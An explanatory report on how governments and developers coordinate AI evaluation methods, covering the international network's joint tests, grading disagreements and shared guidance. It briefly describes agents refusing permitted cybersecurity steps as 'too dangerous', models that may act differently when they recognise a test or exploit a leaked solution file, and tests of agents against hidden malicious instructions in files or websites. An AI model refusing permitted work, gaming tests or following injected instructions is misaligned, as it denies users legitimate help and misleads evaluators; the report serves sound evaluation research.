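# Coordinating methodological standards for AI evaluation across governments, developers and international consortia

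## Who evaluates advanced AI, and what there is to standardise

In November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same AI model and got different scores. An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do or causes when people use it. Companies that build advanced models, government institutes and outside organisations all run evaluations, each largely by its own methods. Since late 2024, nine countries and the European Union have tried to bring those methods closer together through a body now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network).

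Differing scores matter because decisions depend on them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name capabilities they would consider too dangerous without extra safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to build weapons of mass destruction. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), test results serve a similar purpose in each framework, indicating whether a model has one of these capabilities so that the developer can decide on safeguards or further development. If one tester finds that a model has such a capability and another finds that it doesn't, the decision depends on who did the testing. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted in a call for research proposals that "if-then commitments", under which a company promises to act once a model reaches a certain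 ability, rely on accurate evaluations.

### Kinds of evaluation

Evaluation methods differ a good deal in cost and in what they can establish. The table draws on the Forum's report and on NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for evaluators.

| Kind | What the evaluator does | What it yields | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Gives the model a fixed set of tasks; software, often another language model, grades the answers | A quick score, comparable across many models | Favours abilities that software can grade easily |
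| Agent test | Gives the model tools, such as a web browser, and lets it work through a task in many steps | Evidence of how well the model completes long tasks alone | The surrounding software and test environment also affect the score |
| Red-teaming | Probes the system as an adversary would | Weaknesses, especially in safeguards | A failed attack does not rule out a better one |
| Expert assessment | Asks specialists whether the model performs specialised tasks at a professional level | A judgement on work that has no simple answer key | Needs scarce people and more time |
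| Human uplift study | Compares people who have AI access with people who use, for example, only internet search | The change in what people can do | Slow, and sensitive to who takes part |

NAAIMES also lists propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, whatever its abilities.

Benchmarks are usually the cheapest starting point, but they no longer separate the best models once those models all score near the top. A high score may also partly reflect memory if the questions appeared in the model's training data. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is doing this in a new programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

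Developers often combine these methods, starting with the least expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes first comparing a new model, mostly on benchmarks, with an older one considered safe enough to release. If the new model is clearly weaker, testing may stop there. If not, the developer can test for a "bottleneck", a particular skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm. When no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the threat, with and without AI access, and measure how much the model raises people's success rate. These steps may overlap. Two developers can therefore both report that a model falls below a dangerous level, even though one compared benchmark scores and the other ran a trial with human participants.

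### Three kinds of validity

Even a carefully run test can support the wrong conclusion if it lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed ways to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). Suppose researchers time programmers and call the result "coding skill". Their study may show that AI makes programmers faster, but it cannot show that they write better code.

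A study of AI access has internal validity if the access, and nothing else, produced the difference between the groups. If participants in the group without AI use a chatbot at home, the difference will shrink and the study will probably understate the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination and mid-study model updates among the threats particular to AI research. Tests without human participants have a similar problem, since a model that finds a solution file left in the test environment may score well without solving the task.

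A result has external validity if it holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. A two-hour trial with students who use chatbots every day is weak evidence about professionals who rarely use them, or about next year's model. AI evaluation also has a problem that most other fields do not, because a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report anything the model writes that suggests it recognised the test, while acknowledging that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

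Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored studies on several dimensions of validity and classed a claim as speculative if the evidence was insufficient on any one of them.

### Who does the testing, and who writes the rules

Developers have the closest access to their own models and run most of the tests described in their safety frameworks. They share practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose reports describe members' practices but are not binding. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that this can bias results and limit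 standardisation.

Some evaluators of advanced AI are third parties, which test models they did not build. Developers accept the case for them, with conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) said third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supply missing expertise, but only "where appropriate", which leaves a good deal of discretion with the company being tested.

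Government institutes have more standing, though not necessarily more power. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in November 2023, tests models before release but cannot legally compel companies to provide them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as dependent on developers' goodwill. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute that will work with foreign partners towards common standards, although *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) identifies many open questions about its mandate.

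Formal standards bodies are less directly involved in testing. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, together ISO/IEC, publish standards for worldwide use, including a general one on the competence of testing laboratories. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do similar work, and their standards can support compliance with the EU's AI Act. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls for continued coordination with standards bodies but doesn't name any.

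### The Network and its change of name

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments released at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) committed them to advancing AI safety and set four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common testing practices, shared guidance on matters such as interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

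In early December 2025, the Network's members met in San Diego, adopted its present name, which omits the word "safety", and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, in keeping with the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the work to public trust. The announcement contained no separate reason for dropping "safety".

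Some readers accepted the explanation. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* treated the change as a sign that rigorous assessment was becoming more important. Others, including Hersey and Yoo (2025) in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, saw it as part of a pattern. The UK had turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute early in 2025. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), gave it a stronger focus on the potential of commercial AI while keeping its safety testing. NIST's AI consortium also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, when the agency said the group would "continue some of its previous work", as The National (2026) reported.

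Politics explains part of this. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes how "AI safety" became a contentious term in Washington during 2025, and advises Europeans to raise catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety with the United States instead. On that view, a name based on measurement may simply be one that every member can accept.

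Critics think the changes are substantive. *Position* (2026) treats the renaming of the British and American institutes as part of a wider move away from testing for catastrophic risk before release, though it grants that each change had its own cause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further and calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" after a US withdrawal from joint testing. Some evidence supports this. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the Network's three published joint tests and found that the United States did not take part in the third, in July 2025. They found no later published exercise.

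But the United States remains a member, and the Network completed its first best practice guide in July 2026, so "nominal" seems too strong. The guide's scope is a better test of the critics' argument than the name. The guide covers automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities, and leaves red-teaming, propensity and human uplift for possible later work. NAAIMES gives the practical reason that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. But the methods closest to the original concern with harm still lack common guidance. Some members are also working in pairs. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to explore coordinated evaluations and collaborate on technical standards.

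### Five things that can be standardised

Calls for "common standards" can refer to vocabulary, protocols, reporting, capability thresholds or the competence of evaluators. Organisations can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

Even basic terms in AI evaluation, including "evaluation" itself, have no settled meaning. NAAIMES uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks presented to a model and acknowledges that others would call this a benchmark. Open Philanthropy uses it for the whole process of measurement, including test conditions and grading. The meaning of "uplift" varies even more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contrasts a RAND definition covering any improvement in human performance from AI access, a UK AISI definition centred on harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI's occasional use of the word for changes between model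 versions. A policymaker who compares three "uplift" findings may therefore be comparing three different quantities. Shared definitions would expose that mistake, but laboratories that agree on every term can still test in different ways.

An evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including the choice of items, the wording of prompts, tools, scoring and analysis. NAAIMES recommends keeping only the scoring the same whenever evaluators compare models. A prompt that suits one model may hide the ability of another, so evaluators who want to know what a model can do at its best adjust the prompts and settings, a process called elicitation. Two institutes could therefore follow the same guide, use the same questions and scoring rules, and still report different scores because one tuned its prompts and the other held them constant.

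A reporting standard sets out what evaluators must disclose but leaves the choice of method to them. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records the Network's agreement that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Participants in the San Diego discussions could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, and they did not settle how much to publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Good reporting would let a reader work out why two scores differ, but it would not reduce the difference.

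Developers use capability thresholds to decide how to act on evaluation results. Each developer writes its own, so two companies could get the same score on the same test and reach different conclusions about release. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many thresholds refer to an increase in what people can do but don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI help. This omission matters more as more people use AI in ordinary work, because the same model may be a large advance over internet search and a small one over last year's chatbot. Once a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

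Evaluators' competence includes both skill and the conditions needed to use it. AEF-1, an existing standard for independent evaluation, calls for adequate access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to decide on scope, methods and the presentation of findings. A good protocol cannot make up for the lack of these conditions, or for an evaluator's failure to notice that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. Membership of an international group does not prove that an evaluator has these conditions. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running the models in any of the three joint tests, although both did substantial work on translation and analysis, and Kenya also designed new tasks. Public documents do not show whether the two countries chose that role or had no alternative.

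## What happens when several governments run the same test

The November 2024 test, in which three institutes got different scores for one model, was the Network's first joint exercise. Two larger ones followed in 2025. Members ran all three mainly to study their own methods, and the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

### The pilot: a bug and a choice

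In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the first model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They used public benchmarks, and their technical staff met weekly to compare notes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) acknowledges that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for such a model. The Network used them anyway because it wanted to learn how to test together and did not expect new findings about safety.

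One of the easy benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and had it write out its reasoning before the answer. The US and Singapore even used the same eight. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

To find out why, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on output length and the way the scoring software read the output. In a test like this, the model gives its answer after several lines of reasoning, and the software has to find that answer and compare it with the answer key. The software finds no answer if the length limit cuts the model off too early, and it may mark a correct answer wrong if it expects a different format. After the institutes fixed the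 code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score.

The UK's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than the two institutes' stated margins of error would cover. This may be because the UK apparently used different worked examples. But the larger error was gone, and it might never have been noticed if Singapore had tested alone, because 89.9% is a believable score.

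The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, gives the model a passage and asks questions about it, some of which have no answer in the passage. A model that answers one of those has made something up. The score, F1, combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall R (how much of the right answer the model gave), as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this benchmark to see how much the prompts would affect the results.

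| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1, %) | Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, at first 89.9 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, written reasoning, detailed instructions |

The US team, which had spent extra time tuning its prompt to this benchmark, scored 9.4 points higher than the UK team. The pilot cannot show which part of the prompt raised the score, because the US team changed both the reasoning and the instructions.

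Debugging would not close this gap. Everyone agreed that a GSM8K score should be the share of problems the model solved, so software that overlooked a correct answer produced a wrong score. With SQuAD 2.0, the institutes were measuring slightly different things. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability needs its best performance, since an attacker may also take trouble over prompts. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will mislead its staff would learn more from plain instructions, because the staff will probably type those. The institutes would have to decide what the test was for before they could agree on a prompt. In the meantime, they discussed reporting a range of scores across different prompts, which gives readers more information but leaves them to decide what the test is for.

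Whether a setting is a mistake can depend on what the test measures. A length limit that cuts off a calculation before the answer is a mistake, but a limit on an AI system's computing can be sensible if the test measures what the system achieves within that limit. The Network's 2026 guide for evaluators covers both debugging and elicitation, as AISI notes in its account of the Seoul meeting.

### Languages, and who does the grading

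Only the US ran the pilot's third benchmark, MMMLU. It tested the model in fourteen languages, and the model scored highest in English and much lower in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given the model worked examples only in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that working with native speakers would help.

The second exercise tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, first described it in February 2025, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright infringement, and others tried to trick the models into bypassing their safeguards. Singapore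 ran the tests in all ten languages, while other members translated prompts and graded the answers. This avoided most of the technical differences that had caused problems in the pilot, but translation and grading became the main sources of disagreement.

A correctly translated prompt could still lack construct validity, meaning that it no longer tested what it was meant to test. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt about infringing that copyright was no longer a request for anything illegal.

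Both people and a third AI model, the "judge", graded the answers. The human graders and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning but then given harmful help, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The judge accepted an answer that mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need, while the human grader rejected it.

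The effect of such disagreements on a safety score depends on their direction. Suppose that, out of all the answers, the judge accepts a share p that people reject and rejects a share q that people accept. The two disagree on p + q of the answers, but the score moves only by p − q. Random errors in both directions could almost cancel out, whereas a lenient judge will give the model a higher safety score than people would. Vij and colleagues found that the models' scores in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 points of English, so in Japanese the choice of grader could affect the score as much as the choice of language.

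The human grades are also imperfect. Some graders changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had only a few graders, with limited cross-checking. Different people graded each language, so some of the difference between the Japanese and Korean results may come from how strict the graders were. Most results also came from a single run, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar scores.

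### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. The Network published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first part of the exercise as a test of two agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. Two other models and human graders judged the results. The organisers had learned from the previous round to keep the models' verdicts off the human graders' sheets, so that the verdicts would not influence them.

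The larger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages and the smaller one about 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because a pass could mean three different things. On harmful requests, the agent passed by refusing. If the request was harmless but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to resist the instruction without refusing the task. If a harmless request was vague or carried a hidden risk, the agent had to ask for clarification or finish the job safely. An agent that refused everything would pass every task of the first type and fail the rest. The French team concluded that evaluators should report results for the three types separately.

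An agent could also pass because it was incompetent. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task but failed to finish it, and they seemed less able to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The smaller agent looked better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to weak Farsi and expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

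The AI judges did worse than in the second exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better judge disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. Rates ranged from 15% to 41% across languages. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. In one case a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. Agents may be harder to grade because the judge has to follow a whole series of actions instead of reading one answer, but the rise in disagreement does not prove this, since the models, tasks and languages had also changed.

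The direction of the errors also mattered. On the Farsi fraud tasks, the weaker judge was too lenient in 65% of its disagreements with people and too strict in 8%. On the Farsi leak tasks, it was too lenient in 43% and too strict in 56%, so many of these errors would have cancelled out in the overall score.

Each language had only 156 tasks. If these are treated as a random sample, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Many of the gaps between languages are no bigger than that, and each result again came from a single run.

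### Cybersecurity: which settings matter

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two openly available models, labelled E and F. They used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones), in which the agent must solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. The three teams first agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. This was a better experiment than the pilot, where several things had differed at once.

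The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no statistically significant effect. Doubling the limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from 2.5 million to 5 million barely raised success rates.

This result and the pilot's involve effects of similar size, even though the pilot concluded that small differences in method can have a large impact. On Intercode, alternative prompts lowered Model E's score by up to 5.5 points and Model F's by up to 5.7, which is similar to the gap that worried the institutes on GSM8K. The drops look small only beside the difference between benchmarks, which was 57 points for Model E and 48 for Model F. Seah and colleagues also warned that their margins of error were wide, so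 "no significant effect" does not mean that prompts have no effect.

The two exercises also differed in design. In the pilot, the institutes built their tests separately, and the largest error came from the code. In the cybersecurity tests, they agreed on a set-up before changing anything. They also tried only two new prompts, neither of which beat the original, whereas the US had worked to find a prompt that raised its SQuAD score. The results suggest that once institutes share a working set-up, modest changes to it will usually do less harm than a bug or a different choice of tasks.

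A setting such as the token limit can be decisive in one test and irrelevant in another. On GSM8K, the limit could cut off an answer, but on the cybersecurity tasks, both models had stopped making much progress before they had used a million tokens. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it solved almost nothing new when the limit was doubled because it tended to repeat plans that had already failed.

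Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the exception among the settings. As the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried a much wider variety of actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed, probably because its other settings already limited how unusual its output could be, so the same temperature would not have created the same conditions for both models. In the detailed results, E is consistently the sensitive model, but in the summary of findings it is F. UK AISI's web page repeats the summary's version, and a reader who relied on it would probably adjust the wrong model.

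The number of attempts also mattered a good deal. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39, so testing each task only once would have given quite unreliable results. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Evaluators still have to decide whether to report the average success rate or to count a task as solved if the agent succeeds even once. The average matters more to a company that wants a dependable assistant, but a single success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

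### Korea and Singapore build the same test twice

The Network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise. Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, a list of its international activities up to May 2026, contains no later one, and AISI's report on the July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions agents as a subject for future guidance but no new joint test. Korea and Singapore, however, continued testing together, to find out whether agents would leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund.

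Both institutes used the same scenarios, models and type of scoring, but each built its own version of the test. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the first round, in which the best model completed 39% of runs correctly and without a leak in Singapore's version, but only 8% in Korea's. Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order, but a reader would have reached different conclusions from the two versions about whether the best model was good enough to use.

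Singapore AISI attributed the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software around the model. The institutes had deliberately allowed some of these differences to see their effect.

For the second round, the institutes refined the test and used 12 scenarios, half from each country. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe.

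| Model | Singapore's scenarios: Singapore's version | Singapore's scenarios: Korea's version | Korea's scenarios: Singapore's version | Korea's scenarios: Korea's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues took these results as a sign of how difficult it is to reproduce a test with separately built software. Model B's scores on Singapore's scenarios support this, since they differ by 23 points. But the scores in each of the other five pairs are within five points of each other, which is closer than the first round suggested. The models had changed since then, so better coordination may not fully explain the closer agreement.

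Model B's large gap came mainly from different results on whether it had done the job correctly. Leaks contributed little, since on Singapore's scenarios the model was fully safe in every run of Singapore's version and in 98% of runs of Korea's. One possible cause of the gap is the simulated user, a separate AI model that played the customer or employee. In Singapore's version the agent and the user took turns in conversation, while in Korea's the agent had to decide to contact the user through a tool. An agent that was slow to ask questions might do worse in the Korean version. Which version is better depends on how people will use the agent.

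Shared software can prevent some of these differences. Korea built its version on Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK institute, while Singapore used its own system. The Network had already tried Inspect alongside Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore, in the pilot. Programs like these can run a test the same way each time and keep detailed logs, which makes an error like the one on GSM8K easier to find. But two institutes using Inspect can still write different prompts or simulate the user differently.

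### Who took part, and what they tested

The reports on the second and third exercises list the same participants: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The United States is on neither list, though the cybersecurity teams in the third exercise used a version of Cybench created by the US CAISI. CAISI also hosted the Network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego (NIST, 2026), so the US remained active in the discussions about method.

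Anyone could download most of the models used in the three exercises. This helped in studying methods, because every institute could run the same model and look in its own procedures for the cause of any difference in results. But a government that wants to test a company's most advanced model before release needs the company's cooperation, and may have limited time and access. The exercises show little about whether institutes would get matching results under those conditions.

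The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their findings in November 2024. They assessed its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. However, each institute ran its own tests, which gave a broader picture of the model but few pairs of scores to compare.

Public benchmarks also pass on their mistakes to everyone who uses them. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. If every institute runs the same faulty task, their scores may agree perfectly and still be too low. Models may also have seen public questions during training, which would raise everyone's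 scores.

Private questions would reduce both the chance that a model has seen the answers and the chance that outsiders notice a mistake. They would also make it harder for the institutes to exchange code and read each other's transcripts, which is how they found the GSM8K error in the pilot. When a test concerns biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, the transcripts may contain the information an institute is trying to keep secret.

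## How the government network writes shared guidance

The Network's members learned from the joint tests that a length limit, a prompt or a lenient grader can change a score by many points. In 2026 they tried to put these lessons into writing. They completed their first guide for evaluators in July, and much of it comes from a draft that the US institute, CAISI, had published in January.

### From an American draft to a common guide

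CAISI released the draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and adoption is voluntary. It covers only automated benchmarks, with three parts on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

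The Network's members had already discussed the same subject in San Diego in December 2025, and they published the outcome two weeks after the American draft. AISI lists eight areas of consensus. They include clear methods, a separate description of each evaluation, a purpose stated in advance, and a decision on whether to test a model at its best or in ordinary use. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should take steps to make results valid, including estimating uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

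Members left five questions open. They did not settle whether evaluations need a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or what evaluators should prioritise when money and staff are short. The other three questions concerned secrecy, the flexibility of report templates, and how to test whole AI systems instead of the models inside them.

CAISI presented the consensus partly as its own achievement. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it wrote that the agreement reflected many of its ongoing efforts, including the January draft. It said it takes part in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised to keep advocating for US interests. The British account of the same talks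 mentions no national aims.

The July guide partly supports CAISI's claim of influence. NAAIMES names 800-2 as the most notable document it built on and took the design principles of comparability, external validity and cost control from it. But the advice on elicitation, which the American draft calls "performance optimisation", relies heavily on the UK institute's work, and some of the advice on metrics and small trial runs comes from Singapore. National values are hard to find in the guide, since a rule about keeping logs serves every government equally well. They would matter more in deciding what to test, which the guide leaves to the evaluator.

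The Network's July guide cited NIST's 800-2 as an initial public draft, and NIST does not seem to have finalised it since. This is awkward for the Network because the guide refers readers to the draft for detail on most steps. If NIST revises those pages, the shared advice of ten members will change too.

### Two objections to the draft

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, tried the draft out on the problem of whether language models show racial bias when they recommend houses to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, places the most important decisions at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluator who chooses badly can follow the rest of the advice and still miss discrimination.

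NFHA wanted NIST to make tests for discrimination an explicit requirement in fields such as housing, lending and employment. The guideline is voluntary, so such a requirement would take a law. NFHA's more modest proposals, such as having evaluators record whether a benchmark can detect discrimination at all, would fit the draft better. The group also asked NIST to recommend human review, red-teaming and field tests alongside benchmarks. In its own housing test, people who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

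Researchers at Princeton objected to measuring little except accuracy, though not to automated benchmarks themselves. Two AI agents that each complete 70% of their tasks have the same average score, but one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. A company can give the tasks the first agent fails to someone else, but it cannot know when to step in for the second.

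Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which the researchers gave agents each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic part of any protocol, whereas the draft discussed them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Network's guide takes a position close to the draft's, recommending several trials per question but basing the number on the budget.

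### Tuning a prompt without inflating the score

Under the July guide, an evaluator begins by writing down why the test is necessary and which ability, or "construct", it should measure. The evaluator should also state what the definition leaves out and separate any component skills. A science test with long, dense questions, for example, also measures reading. The evaluator looks for suitable benchmarks and inspects some of their questions only after defining the construct. NAAIMES also wants evaluators to make a deliberate decision about automated grading, because they may otherwise drift towards tasks that software can grade.

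Because the guide fixes only the scoring across models and lets prompts vary with the purpose, an evaluator may fit a prompt too closely to the questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings
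- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the final run.

An invented example shows why the last set matters. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. An evaluator tries 20 prompts on all 100 questions and reports the best score. The scores will vary by chance around 60%, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points. The highest of 20 such scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above 60%, so the evaluator will typically report about 69%. On fresh questions, the winning prompt would score about 60%, because the extra nine points came from luck.

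If the evaluator instead tunes on 75 questions and reports the result on the other 25, the score will no longer be too high on average, but with so few questions its margin of error is about 19 points either way. With 1,000 questions, 250 of them reserved for the final run, the margin shrinks to about six points. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. This is a serious limitation for small benchmarks such as Cybench, which the institutes used in their joint cybersecurity tests. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a final score would depend on 8 to 12 of them.

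The division can also create new disagreements when a benchmark doesn't come with ready-made sets, because each evaluator makes its own and two institutes may report scores on different questions. In the example, the scores of two teams with 25 final questions each would differ by more than ten points nearly half the time, even with the same model and prompt. The teams could avoid this by agreeing on one division in advance.

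NAAIMES also suggests using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, in case a provider is serving a faulty version of the model. That set is too small for this check. With five questions and one attempt at each, scores can only be multiples of 20%, so the check would detect little besides a very large drop in performance.

### Logs, graders and cheating

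NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs of what the tested model did and, if an AI model graded the answers, of how it reached its verdicts. The evaluator should also record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code, and label each run as a trial or a final test. Such logs exposed the GSM8K error in the pilot.

For advice on reading logs, the guide refers to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which staff of the UK and US institutes wrote with researchers from several other organisations. The seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, turn the general question into a specific one, build a "scanner" to search for the answer, check the scanner, and use the results. A scanner may be a simple keyword search or a language model with instructions on what to look for.

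Their worked example starts with a surprisingly low score on Cybench. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. The low score partly reflected unwillingness, which looks the same as inability in a pass rate. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. So the team used a language model to sort the transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to complete refusal.

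This scanner agreed with a human label on 99% of 400 transcripts. One researcher supplied all the labels, which makes the figure less reassuring. The team also used those transcripts to improve its definition of an indirect refusal and then tested the scanner on them again, which is the same mistake as tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score. Dubois and colleagues advise checking a scanner again whenever the model behind it changes, but they name GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and give the result for Sonnet 4 in the next.

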